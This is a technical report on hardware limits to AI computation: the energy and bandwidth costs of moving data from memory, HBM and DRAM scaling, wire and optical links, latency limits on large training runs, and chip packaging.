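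Data from the larger memory levels has farther to travel. Sending a bit along a wire requires charging the wire, and longer wires have more capacitance, so the energy grows with distance. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy of a 16-bit FLOP at about 0.15 picojoules, moving one bit across a chip at 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from DRAM at about 5 picojoules. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip therefore takes about 64 times as much energy as a 16-bit FLOP, and reading it from DRAM takes about 530 times as much.

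The standard reference for these energy figures is a table for 45 nm chips that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) quotes its main figures, and *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) gives figures for 7 nm. In the last column, the range for HBM is 3.44 to 6.73 picojoules per bit. *RPU* (2026) cites the lower figure for HBM3E, the previous generation. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates the higher figure for HBM4, using a model built on measurements of HBM2 chips.

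| Operation (energy in picojoules) | 45 nm | 7 nm | Newer estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 0.03 | – |
| 16-bit FLOP | – | 0.11–0.21 | 0.15 |
| 32-bit FLOP (multiplication) | 3.7 | 1.31 | – |
| Reading 64 bits from on-chip SRAM | 10–100 | 7.5 (small block) | – |
| Reading 64 bits from HBM | – | 350 | 220–430 |
| Reading 64 bits from DDR DRAM | 1,300–2,600 | 1,300 | – |

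At 45 nm, a read from DDR memory took at least 350 times as much energy as a 32-bit multiplication. At 7 nm it took about 1,000 times as much, because multiplication needed less energy than before while the read did not. *Exstill* (2026) summarizes the Google study behind the 7 nm figures, which found that between the two nodes, energy use fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 for arithmetic, 1.3 to 2.4 for reading a small block of SRAM, and less than 2 for driving a given length of wire.

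Very little of the energy goes into the memory cell. Storing a bit in a DRAM cell takes about 0.01 picojoules, while Patel, Koch and Tanj estimate that the interface accounts for roughly 95% of the energy HBM uses, so shortening the path that data travels saves a lot of energy. *RPU* proposes a much smaller HBM module, with 768 MB of capacity, that would need only 1.45 picojoules per bit, though each gigabyte would cost 1.81 times as much.

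### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a program depends on how often the program reuses what it fetches. Arithmetic intensity, I, is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. If a chip can do P operations per second and its memory can move B bytes per second, the program's speed is at most

min(P, B × I)

This is the roofline model, named for the shape of its graph. The limit rises with I until I = P/B, then stays flat. Memory limits speed below that value, and arithmetic limits it above.

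An illustrative chip with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has its corner at 625 operations per byte. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, at one byte per number, takes 137 billion operations on 50 MB of data, or about 2,700 per byte if the chip moves each number only once. This is above the corner, so arithmetic is the limit. Training and prefill, the stage in which a model processes a whole prompt at once, both consist largely of such multiplications.

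Generating text, a stage called decode, is by contrast limited by how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. One with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, which takes about 8.8 milliseconds to read at 8 TB/s. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 140 billion operations, which take about 0.03 milliseconds. One user therefore gets at most 114 tokens per second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, so a chip with ten times the FLOP/s would produce the text no faster.

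### Serving many users at once

Batching narrows this gap. If the chip generates the next token for 32 users together, it reads each weight once and uses it 32 times. If the weights were the only data the chip had to read, a batch of about 310 users would keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

Users share the model's weights, but each user's conversation has its own key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token. The cache saves the model from recomputing the whole conversation for each new token, but the model has to read it at every step. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the cache at 1.3 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000, at 16 bits per number. At 8 bits, these sizes halve. The table uses the 8-bit sizes and assumes that the illustrative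 chip has 192 GB of memory.

| Users | Context (tokens) | Data read per step | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 71 GB | 8.8 ms | 0.03 ms | 113 | 113 |
| 32 | 4,000 | 91 GB | 11.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 87 | 2,800 |
| 180 | 4,000 | 191 GB | 23.9 ms | 5.4 ms | 42 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 128,000 | 177 GB | 22.2 ms | 0.5 ms | 45 | 225 |

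With short contexts, batching multiplies the chip's output by 66, but arithmetic never becomes the limit because each added user requires about 0.03 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.08 milliseconds of reading from memory. Adding enough users could make arithmetic the limit only with contexts shorter than about 1,400 tokens. With long contexts, five users fill the memory, and the arithmetic circuits are still idle about 98% of the time.

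Batching saves energy as well as time. At 5 picojoules per bit, the single user's token takes about 2.8 joules for memory reads and 0.02 joules for arithmetic. With 180 users, the memory energy falls to about 0.04 joules per token. Moving a single number therefore takes hundreds of times more energy than computing with it, but the ratio is much smaller in a well-run data center.

### Limits on generating text

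*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, extended this kind of calculation to groups of chips. Its model, LIMINAL, calculates the time for one step as the larger of arithmetic time and memory time, plus any time the chips spend waiting for each other. It assumes the chips always fetch data in time and software adds no delay, so its results are upper limits on speed. The researchers applied it to three open language models, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and several kinds of memory.

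The study's baseline chip had 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so bandwidth limits it on any workload that does fewer than about 560 operations per byte. Even with 32 users, the arithmetic intensity was only 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. With a short context, eight chips could give one user of the Llama model 86 tokens per second, and 128 chips could give 776. Using 16 times as many chips made the model only nine times faster because the chips have to combine their results three times in each of its 126 layers. At 1.5 microseconds each, these exchanges take about 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds that 128 chips need per token.

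Memory with about four times the bandwidth would roughly triple the speed. Davies and colleagues concluded that hardware could reach 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. Real systems also lose time to overheads that LIMINAL leaves out. In *Exstill*'s example of a model with 8 billion weights, a token takes 3.85 milliseconds, of which only 2.8 depend on the model's size.

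Keeping all the weights in SRAM would avoid DRAM. The SRAM chip in the Nvidia study had 117 TB/s of bandwidth but held only 512 MB, so the 70 GB model would need at least 137 such chips. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that Cerebras and Groq, which built chips full of SRAM, later had to add external DRAM.

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, reviewed hardware trends and published designs rather than building a model. They found that decode needs higher memory bandwidth and faster links between chips far more than it needs extra arithmetic. Several recent changes in AI add to the demand for memory. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text, contexts have become longer, and mixture-of-experts models store many groups of weights but use only a few for each token. Of the trends they list, only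 diffusion, which generates all of its output at once and then refines it, mainly increases the need for arithmetic. They recommend research on high-bandwidth flash memory, processors placed near memory, memory stacked on logic, and faster links.

### How fast the gap is growing

Several records allow a comparison of arithmetic speed with memory bandwidth. The table converts each into growth per two years.

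| Hardware | Period | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs, 64-bit (Ma and Patterson) | 2012–2022 | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Google TPUs, 16-bit (Jouppi and colleagues) | 2017–2025 | 2.7× | 1.8× |
| Google TPUs, lowest precision available | 2017–2025 | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| AI accelerators in general (Micron) | not stated | about 3× | under 2× |

The last row comes from a Micron talk reported in ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Micron sells HBM and benefits when people think memory is scarce, but its figures agree with those of its customers.

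The 16-bit row is the fairest measure for Google's chips. Precision is the number of bits used to store a number. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the arithmetic speed but also halves the bytes that must be moved for each number. To stay fully busy, Google's 2017 chip had to perform about 130 operations on each number it fetched, while Ironwood has to perform about 630 at either precision. Lower precision makes decode faster but doesn't close the gap between arithmetic and data movement.

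### Why DRAM is hard to shrink

DRAM is no longer getting cheaper and denser, which makes more bandwidth harder to afford. Each DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, which a single transistor connects to a wire shared with many other cells. Patel, Koch and Tanj put a full charge at about 40,000 electrons. To read the bit, the chip lets that charge flow onto the shared wire, whose capacitance is about five times the cell's, so only a weak signal remains. A circuit called a sense amplifier compares the signal with the voltage of an unused neighboring wire, then restores the full charge. Capacitors also leak, so the chip has to refresh every cell about 30 times a second.

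A capacitor's capacitance is proportional to the area of its plates. In a tall, narrow cylinder, halving the width means doubling the height to store the same charge. Today's DRAM capacitors are already about 1,000 nanometers tall and only tens of nanometers wide, and manufacturers struggle to etch such deep holes straight and coat their walls evenly. Storing less charge is also difficult, because sense amplifiers become less sensitive as they shrink.

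As a result, DRAM density only doubled in the decade to 2024, whereas at its fastest it grew about a hundredfold per decade. According to Ma and Patterson, growth in capacity per die has also slowed. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years, but the fourfold increase from the 8-gigabit die, which appeared in 2014, will take more than ten.

Manufacturers next plan to stand the transistor upright beneath the capacitor. This reduces the cell's area from six to four times the square of the narrowest line width, which allows at most 1.5 times as many bits in the same area. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT demonstrated such cells in 2023. One-bit cells in a flat grid cannot get any smaller than that without finer lines. 3D DRAM, which is still in development, would build many layers of cells within one die, as flash makers already do, so density could grow with the number of layers. This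 would mainly add capacity, since the data would still have to leave the die through its interface.

### What HBM4 provides

HBM gets its bandwidth from many wires rather than from faster memory cells. Vertical connections link the stacked dies, and a layer of fine wiring under the processor and memory, called an interposer, carries signals between the two. The table gives the highest figures Ma and Patterson list for each generation.

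| Generation | Introduced | Data wires | Gigabits/s per wire | GB/s per stack | GiB per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 |

Bandwidth per memory stack has doubled about every three and a quarter years. Total bandwidth per accelerator has grown faster because newer accelerators use more stacks, but the stacks have to fit along the edges of the processor.

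Energy per bit has hardly improved from HBM3E to HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* estimates that HBM4 at 8 gigabits per second per wire uses almost exactly as much energy per bit as HBM3E at 6.4, and at most 6% less if manufacturers lower its voltages. Power therefore rises almost in proportion to bandwidth. Ma and Patterson's rough figure of 40 watts per HBM4 stack implies only about 3.1 picojoules per bit, less than half the modeled value, perhaps because the two estimates count different parts of the path. At full bandwidth, eight stacks would draw roughly 400 watts using the lower estimate of energy per bit and 880 using the higher.

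HBM is also expensive. Micron says HBM takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, for the same capacity, partly because the vertical connections take up space. Some stacks are also lost to failed bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks with eight DRAM dies work, but only 85% of those with sixteen do. Patel, Koch and Tanj attributed more than half of the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 to its HBM, and more than 60% for the next generation, Blackwell. According to Ma and Patterson, HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of DDR4, an older ordinary DRAM, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Ordinary DRAM has since become scarce. Lemieux and Overton report that DDR5 prices rose fivefold between September 2025 and August 2026, as factories switched to HBM.

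HBM4 is now in mass production. SK Hynix reportedly began volume shipments of stacks with 12 DRAM dies to Nvidia at the end of June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*). By December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). At 72 GPUs per rack and eight stacks per GPU, those racks use about 576,000 stacks a month.

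Customers were still testing stacks with 16 dies in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026). A stack cannot be taller than the 775-micrometer-thick processor next to it, so adding layers requires thinner dies. *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers* (Chen, 2026) reports that the successor, HBM4E, has reached customers only as samples. SK Hynix advertises 4 TB/s and 48 GB per stack for HBM4E, according to *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026).

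Plans beyond that are uncertain. Nvidia had planned 1 TB of HBM4E for each Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is now moving from 12 layers to 8 to save money. A projection from the Korean university KAIST, summarized by 3D InCites, runs through HBM8 and has HBM7 reaching 24 TB/s and 160 watts per stack. Energy per bit would have to fall from about 4.7 picojoules, based on KAIST's figures for HBM4, to about 0.8. That is a much larger improvement than the one from HBM3E to HBM4. Stacking DRAM directly on the processor might come close, at 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit according to *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026), but it makes cooling harder.

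### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash, which the storage company SanDisk first proposed, would stack flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, one such stack holds 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack, and can be read at the same 1,638 GB/s. It might use up to twice the power. Each read takes microseconds instead of tens of nanoseconds and returns at least 4,096 bytes. Repeated writing also wears out the cells. Weights suit these constraints because they do not change while a model is in use, but the key-value cache changes with every token and would have to stay in DRAM.

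Flash with the bandwidth of HBM would not generate tokens any faster for the dense 70-billion-weight model, because the chip would still have to read all 70 GB for each one. A mixture-of-experts model would gain more, since it has to store all its weights but reads only some of them for each token. Larger stacks would let it run on fewer chips.

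## How fast and how far can signals travel?

Most of the energy used in a memory read goes into the path between memory and processor, and much of that path is wire. Unlike transistors, wires barely improve when made smaller.

### Why thin wires are slow

Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per unit length. Its capacitance per unit length stays the same, because capacitance per unit length depends only on the shape of the wire and its surroundings. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (Miller, 2016) gives about 2 picofarads per centimeter for on-chip wires spaced 80 nanometers apart. A coaxial cable a centimeter thick is about 100,000 times larger but has a similar capacitance of 1.5 picofarads per centimeter.

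A signal has to charge the wire's capacitance C through its resistance R, which takes a time proportional to R × C. Both are proportional to the wire's length, so the delay grows with the square of the length. Dennard scaling divides every dimension by k, which gives a shortened wire k times the resistance and 1/k of the capacitance. Its delay therefore stays the same, while the transistors it connects get faster. A wire that still has to cross the whole chip doesn't get shorter, so its delay grows by a factor of k².

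A copper wire 100 nanometers wide and tall has a resistance of about 1,700 ohms per millimeter, even at copper's normal resistivity. The standard formula for the delay of a long wire is 0.38 × R × C, where R is the wire's total resistance and C is its total capacitance. It gives about 130 picoseconds for a one-millimeter wire and 13,000 picoseconds for a one-centimeter wire. By comparison, a logic gate driving three others switches in about 3 picoseconds.

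Designers respond by sending long-distance signals through thick wires in the chip's upper layers, which leaves room for fewer wires. Markov writes in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* that copper wires can be fast or dense but not both. Some wires on a chip are 32 times thicker than others. Designers also insert amplifiers called repeaters, which divide a wire into short sections so that delay grows only in proportion to length. Even with repeaters, signals travel at a fifth of the speed of light or less. According to Miller, repeaters make up 50 to 80% of a chip's logic gates, and Markov estimates that wires and repeaters use 30 to 60% of its energy.

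### Copper and ruthenium

Copper also conducts worse in narrow wires. An electron in copper normally travels about 40 nanometers between collisions. In a wire narrower than that, it also hits the walls and the boundaries between crystals, which adds resistance. The wire also needs a lining to keep copper atoms out of the insulator, and the lining conducts poorly. At N2's wire pitch of 22 nanometers, a wire is about 11 nanometers wide, so a 2-nanometer lining on each side would leave only 7 nanometers for copper.

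Ruthenium normally has about four times the resistivity of copper. But its electrons travel only about 7 nanometers between collisions, so narrowing a ruthenium wire raises its resistivity less than it would copper's, and the wire can work with little or no lining. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) report in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that imec's roadmap switches to ruthenium between A14 and A10, starting with the lowest wiring layer. imec has built two layers of ruthenium wires at a 16-nanometer pitch, with a yield above 80%.

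Samsung grew ruthenium with 99% of its crystals facing the same way, which reduced the resistance of very fine lines by 46%. This reduction appears to be relative to ruthenium deposited by other methods, so it does not show how much a chip would gain from replacing copper with ruthenium.

### The energy of one bit

A better metal makes a wire faster but does not reduce the energy needed to charge it. One centimeter of wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, so at 0.7 volts a full cycle of charging and discharging uses

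CV² = 2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.7² ≈ 0.98 picojoules

Random data needs less energy because the signal changes on only half of the bits, and each change uses half the energy of a full cycle. The average is therefore CV²/4, or about 0.25 picojoules per bit, not counting the repeaters.

Only a shorter wire, a lower voltage or a lower capacitance saves energy in this calculation, which does not include the wire's thickness. Voltage has almost stopped falling, and air gaps between wires can reduce capacitance only modestly. Shrinking a circuit still saves energy in its local wires, because they become shorter.

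### The speed of light

At a clock speed of 1.83 GHz, light in a vacuum travels about 16 centimeters per cycle. A signal on a chip travels at a fifth of that speed, or about 3.3 centimeters per cycle. A square die of 800 square millimeters is 2.8 centimeters wide, so a signal can cross it in one cycle, but a round trip takes longer. In glass fiber, light travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so crossing 10 meters of a data center takes 50 nanoseconds, or about 90 cycles.

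### Links between chips

Connections leave a die at its edge or through its surface. Doubling the side of a square die makes room for four times the circuits but only twice as many connections along its edge.

The densest links join dies in the same package. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) describes a TSMC link that fits 64 lanes in each direction, at 32 gigabits per second per lane, into 0.388 millimeters of die edge. That is about 5,300 gigabits per second per millimeter each way. Samsung's interface to LPDDR6, an ordinary low-power DRAM, reaches about 130.

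Longer links have to send more bits through fewer wires, and copper loses more of the signal as the data rate rises. At higher frequencies, current flows in a thinner layer at the metal's surface, about 2 micrometers deep at 1 GHz and 0.3 at 50 GHz, and the insulation absorbs more energy. By Miller's rule for simple on-off signals, the maximum bit rate is proportional to the wire's cross-section divided by the square of its length. A cable one square centimeter in cross-section can carry about 1 gigabit per second over 10 meters, or 100 gigabits per second over 1 meter. Engineers exceed this limit with circuits that repair distorted signals and with codes that use several voltage levels, but both take extra energy.

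| Link | Distance | Energy (picojoules per bit) |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip wire at 0.7 volts, random data | 1 cm | 0.25 |
| Microsoft link between dies (Ahmad and colleagues) | within a package | 0.25–0.33 |
| TSMC link between dies (Ahmad and colleagues) | 1.7 mm | 0.36 |
| Electrical links off the chip, 2016 (Miller) | centimeters and up | 1–20 |
| Marvell optical transceiver, without its optical parts (Ahmad and colleagues) | 40 km | 3.72 |

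Fiber can carry signals much farther for relatively little extra energy. The Marvell device uses about ten times as much energy per bit as TSMC's link and reaches more than 20 million times as far, though the light takes 200 microseconds to arrive. Much of the energy in optical links goes to the electronics at the two ends.

### Co-packaged optics

In a conventional network switch, the signal leaves the switch chip as a voltage and crosses the circuit board to a pluggable module at the front of the machine. Nvidia puts the loss on this route at 22 decibels, so less than 1% of the signal's power arrives. A signal processor in the module restores the signal before a laser sends it down a fiber.

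Co-packaged optics moves the conversion from electrical signals to light onto the same substrate as the chip, as Razdan, Traverso and Torza describe in *Co-Packaged Optics Integration for Hyperscale Networking*. A laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator writes the data onto it. Nvidia's modulator is a microscopic ring next to the light's path. Voltage changes the wavelength that the ring traps, which dims or brightens the beam. Each pulse has one of four brightness levels, so it carries two bits, and Nvidia reaches 200 gigabits per second on one wavelength. At the other end, a photodiode turns the light back into current, which circuits amplify and convert into a digital signal.

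The shorter electrical path loses only about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the power arrives and the link no longer needs the separate signal processor. The link also needs two lasers for every 1.6 terabits per second instead of eight, according to Nvidia's (2025) Hot Chips presentation.

Switches with co-packaged optics are now shipping. Micas Networks began volume production of a switch with Broadcom's co-packaged optics in 2025, Converge Digest reported. Nvidia's Ethernet version has entered full production, according to StorageReview. The cloud company Lambda has received Nvidia's version for InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters. Nvidia calls this installation the first large-scale deployment of the technology, while Lambda describes taking "an early look".

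The best evidence of power savings comes from Meta, which ran co-packaged and pluggable optics side by side. Over about 15 million device-hours, the co-packaged devices used roughly 65% less power and ran about five times as long between failures, Converge Digest reported. That makes them about 2.9 times as power-efficient, slightly less than the 3.5 times Nvidia advertises for its own. The percentage saved across a whole switch is smaller because the switch chip still needs power. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* gives a switch power of 3.95 kilowatts instead of about 7.0, or 44% less, though these may be rated values rather than measurements.

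Lambda estimates that a cluster of 128,000 GPUs would need about 655,000 pluggable modules for these links, or about five per GPU, according to Converge Digest. The main worry about moving this hardware into the package is repair. A technician can replace a failed pluggable module in minutes, while a failure inside the package could disable several ports or the whole switch.

These products connect switches. Bringing light directly to the accelerator would save more, because an optical engine on the interposer could use the short, parallel links that already join dies. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to take a few more years.

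### How little energy could an optical link use?

Miller argues that optical links could eventually use less than 0.01 picojoules per bit over distances of up to 10 meters. An electrical signal has to charge the whole wire, or at least the stretch that one bit occupies. Light only has to charge the detector, where each photon releases about one electron. If the detector and the transistor next to it have a combined capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads, a pulse of about 0.03 femtojoules is enough, with some amplification. (A femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule.)

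If only one-eightieth of the light reaches the detector, the laser has to emit 2.4 femtojoules per bit, which takes 8 femtojoules of electricity at 30% efficiency. The modulator and its driver add at most about 1 femtojoule each, bringing the total to just under 10 femtojoules per bit. The 0.7-volt wire uses more than that to carry a bit half a millimeter.

Reducing the energy used for light would not achieve this alone, because the circuits that pack slow data streams into a fast one, recover the timing and encode the data use about 2 picojoules per bit. Miller proposes removing these circuits by sending thousands of parallel beams at the chip's clock speed, about 2 GHz. Engineers would cut the fibers to lengths that make every signal arrive at a known point in the clock cycle. Fiber is stable enough for this because the delay through 10 meters changes by about 30 picoseconds over a temperature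 range of 100 °C, while a clock cycle lasts 500 picoseconds.

The detector is the hardest part. Every micrometer of wire between it and the transistor adds about 0.2 femtofarads, twice the capacitance Miller allows for the whole input, so manufacturers would have to build detectors almost on top of the transistors. Current products are far from this. Nvidia presented a design in 2026 that is a step toward what Miller describes. It sends data on eight wavelengths at 32 gigabits per second each and the clock signal on a ninth, so the receiver need not recover the timing from the data.

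### Limits on the largest training runs

Bandwidth and delay also limit how many chips can usefully train one model. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models training runs that have to finish in three months, so larger runs need more GPUs. The GPUs can divide the work by training examples, by pieces of each matrix, by layers, or by experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The paper uses a program to search for the fastest combination at each run size.

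With more GPUs, each one gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. A cube-shaped piece with side d requires d³ multiplications but only about d² numbers from elsewhere, so the smaller the piece, the more data the GPU needs per operation. At some point the network or memory can no longer supply data fast enough. The table gives the size of training run at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The baseline is Nvidia H100s in groups of eight, connected by NVLink within each group and by slower InfiniBand between groups.

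| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Mixture of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Short delays and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

Past the bandwidth limit, extra GPUs still speed up training, but each contributes less. Latency, the delay before a result arrives, sets a harder limit, because layers and training steps have to run in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication. One step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allows about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is about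 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per weight, which gives a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the largest possible run in three months is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, regardless of the number of GPUs.

The researchers expected training runs to reach 10²⁸ FLOP about three years after their 2024 paper and the latency limit after about seven, if runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Cost may limit growth before latency does, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

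The result depends heavily on how many tokens a model can usefully process per step. In the baseline, this batch size grows with the one-sixth power of training compute. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found growth closer to the one-third power, which would raise the baseline bandwidth limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that growth rate optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models had trained on more data than the 20-token rule recommends. Wider models with fewer layers would also allow larger training runs, and doubling the training time would quadruple the latency limit. GPU failures, which the baseline leaves out, would lower the limits.

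Newer systems raise the bandwidth limit mainly by making the groups of GPUs larger. In the paper's simplified formula, the limit grows with the square of the number of GPUs in a group, if each GPU keeps its share of the outside network. Going from 8 GPUs to 72, as in Nvidia's current racks, would therefore multiply the limit by 81. Other constraints would limit the run before then, so a dense run on such racks might stay efficient up to roughly 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the table's figure for NVLink everywhere.

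Faster GPUs can have the opposite effect. In the same formula, doubling arithmetic speed alone cuts the limit 16-fold, while doubling arithmetic speed, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth together raises it fourfold. The H100's limit is slightly lower than that of its predecessor, the A100 (3 × 10²⁸), because its arithmetic speed improved more than its bandwidth. If arithmetic speed grew 2.7-fold every two years, as in Google's TPUs, and both kinds of bandwidth grew 1.8-fold, the limit for groups of a fixed size would fall by about a third every two years.

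Optical links can add bandwidth but cannot remove the delay. Half of the assumed 9 microseconds is the minimum time an A100 took to multiply even tiny matrices. Light in fiber travels only 1.8 kilometers in 9 microseconds, so GPUs that exchange results at every layer have to be close together. Sites tens of kilometers apart can still share a training run if each works on different examples, because they then need to combine results only once per step.

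## Can chips be stacked and enlarged, and can the heat get out?

Shorter links save time and energy, so engineers try to fit as much silicon as possible within a few centimeters. Lithography and defects limit the size of a single die. Packages and stacks can grow well beyond that size, until heat becomes the main limit.

### How large can one die be?

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask, also called a reticle, onto the wafer one exposure at a time. According to DIGITIMES, an EUV machine can expose at most 858 square millimeters at once (26 by 33 millimeters). Large AI dies are already close to this reticle limit. High-NA machines expose half as much at a time, so a die of the same size would need two exposures that line up almost perfectly.

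Large dies also fail more often. If defects land at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the share of dies of area A that have no defect is

yield = e^(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 45% of dies of 8 square centimeters work, compared with 82% of dies of 2 square centimeters. Four small dies have the same total area as one large die, and the chance that all four work is also 45%. Splitting the die helps because the manufacturer can test the small dies and discard the bad ones before joining the rest. As a result, one working large die uses 17.8 square centimeters of wafer on average, while four working small dies use 9.8.

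The formula underestimates the share of usable dies for most AI chips. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any. A GPU also has many identical cores, so its maker can disable a faulty one and still sell the chip.

The table compares three ways past the reticle limit.

| Method | Distance between connections | Bandwidth | Energy per bit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies side by side on an interposer | about 40 µm | 5 Tb/s each way per mm of die edge | 0.25–0.36 pJ | Most AI accelerators |
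| Dies bonded face to face | 6 µm | 28 Tb/s per mm² of surface | 0.0025 pJ, wire only | AMD 3D V-Cache and MI350, Intel Clearwater Forest |
| One processor per wafer | Ordinary chip wiring | 214,000 Tb/s in total between cores | 0.25 pJ per cm, wire only | Cerebras WSE-3 |

### Dies on an interposer

Chiplets are dies designed to work together in one package. TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packages place chiplets and stacks of HBM side by side on an interposer and connect them to it with tiny solder joints called microbumps. The bandwidth in the table comes from a test chip described in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*, and is close to that of the TSMC link between dies that Ahmad and colleagues described.

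TSMC now mass-produces CoWoS packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 square millimeters. More than 98% of them work, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. An even larger version, with up to 24 stacks, should follow in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026).

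Interposers of that size fit badly on round wafers. A square of 14 reticles is 110 millimeters wide, and only three fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. A rectangular glass panel of 510 by 515 millimeters would hold 16. EMSNow's *2026 IEEE Electronic Components and Technology Conference (ECTC)* describes a machine from the Japanese company USHIO that can expose an area of 18 reticles on such a panel at once, though with lines no finer than 1.5 micrometers. Large packages can also crack as they heat up and cool down, because silicon expands less than the plastic around it. TSMC found that the silicon and plastic are most likely to separate at the corners of the dies.

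### Dies bonded face to face

Stacking two dies shortens the path between them from millimeters to micrometers. The dies can be joined with small solder bumps called microbumps, but solder takes up space, and the connections in TSMC's microbump stacks are at least 16 micrometers apart, according to SemiWiki. Hybrid bonding joins the dies without solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, with copper pads a few nanometers below the surrounding insulator. The insulators stick together at room temperature, and heating then makes the copper pads expand and join.

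Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC has reduced the distance between bonds from 9 micrometers to 6 and plans to reach 4.5 by 2029. Dies bonded face to face can exchange about 14,000 signals per square millimeter, compared with about 1,500 when the signals have to pass through the silicon of one die. The bandwidth in the table assumes 2 gigabits per second for each signal. The energy figure assumes 100 micrometers of wire at 0.7 volts and leaves out the circuits at either end.

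AMD has sold processors with extra cache bonded on top for several years. Its MI350 accelerator combines hybrid bonding with an interposer, as the newsletter fundaai describes. Intel began shipping its first processor with hybrid bonding, Clearwater Forest, in the first half of 2026. HBM still uses microbumps. For HBM4, the standards body JEDEC raised the maximum stack height from 720 to 775 micrometers so that manufacturers could add layers without switching to hybrid bonding, which makes thinner joints.

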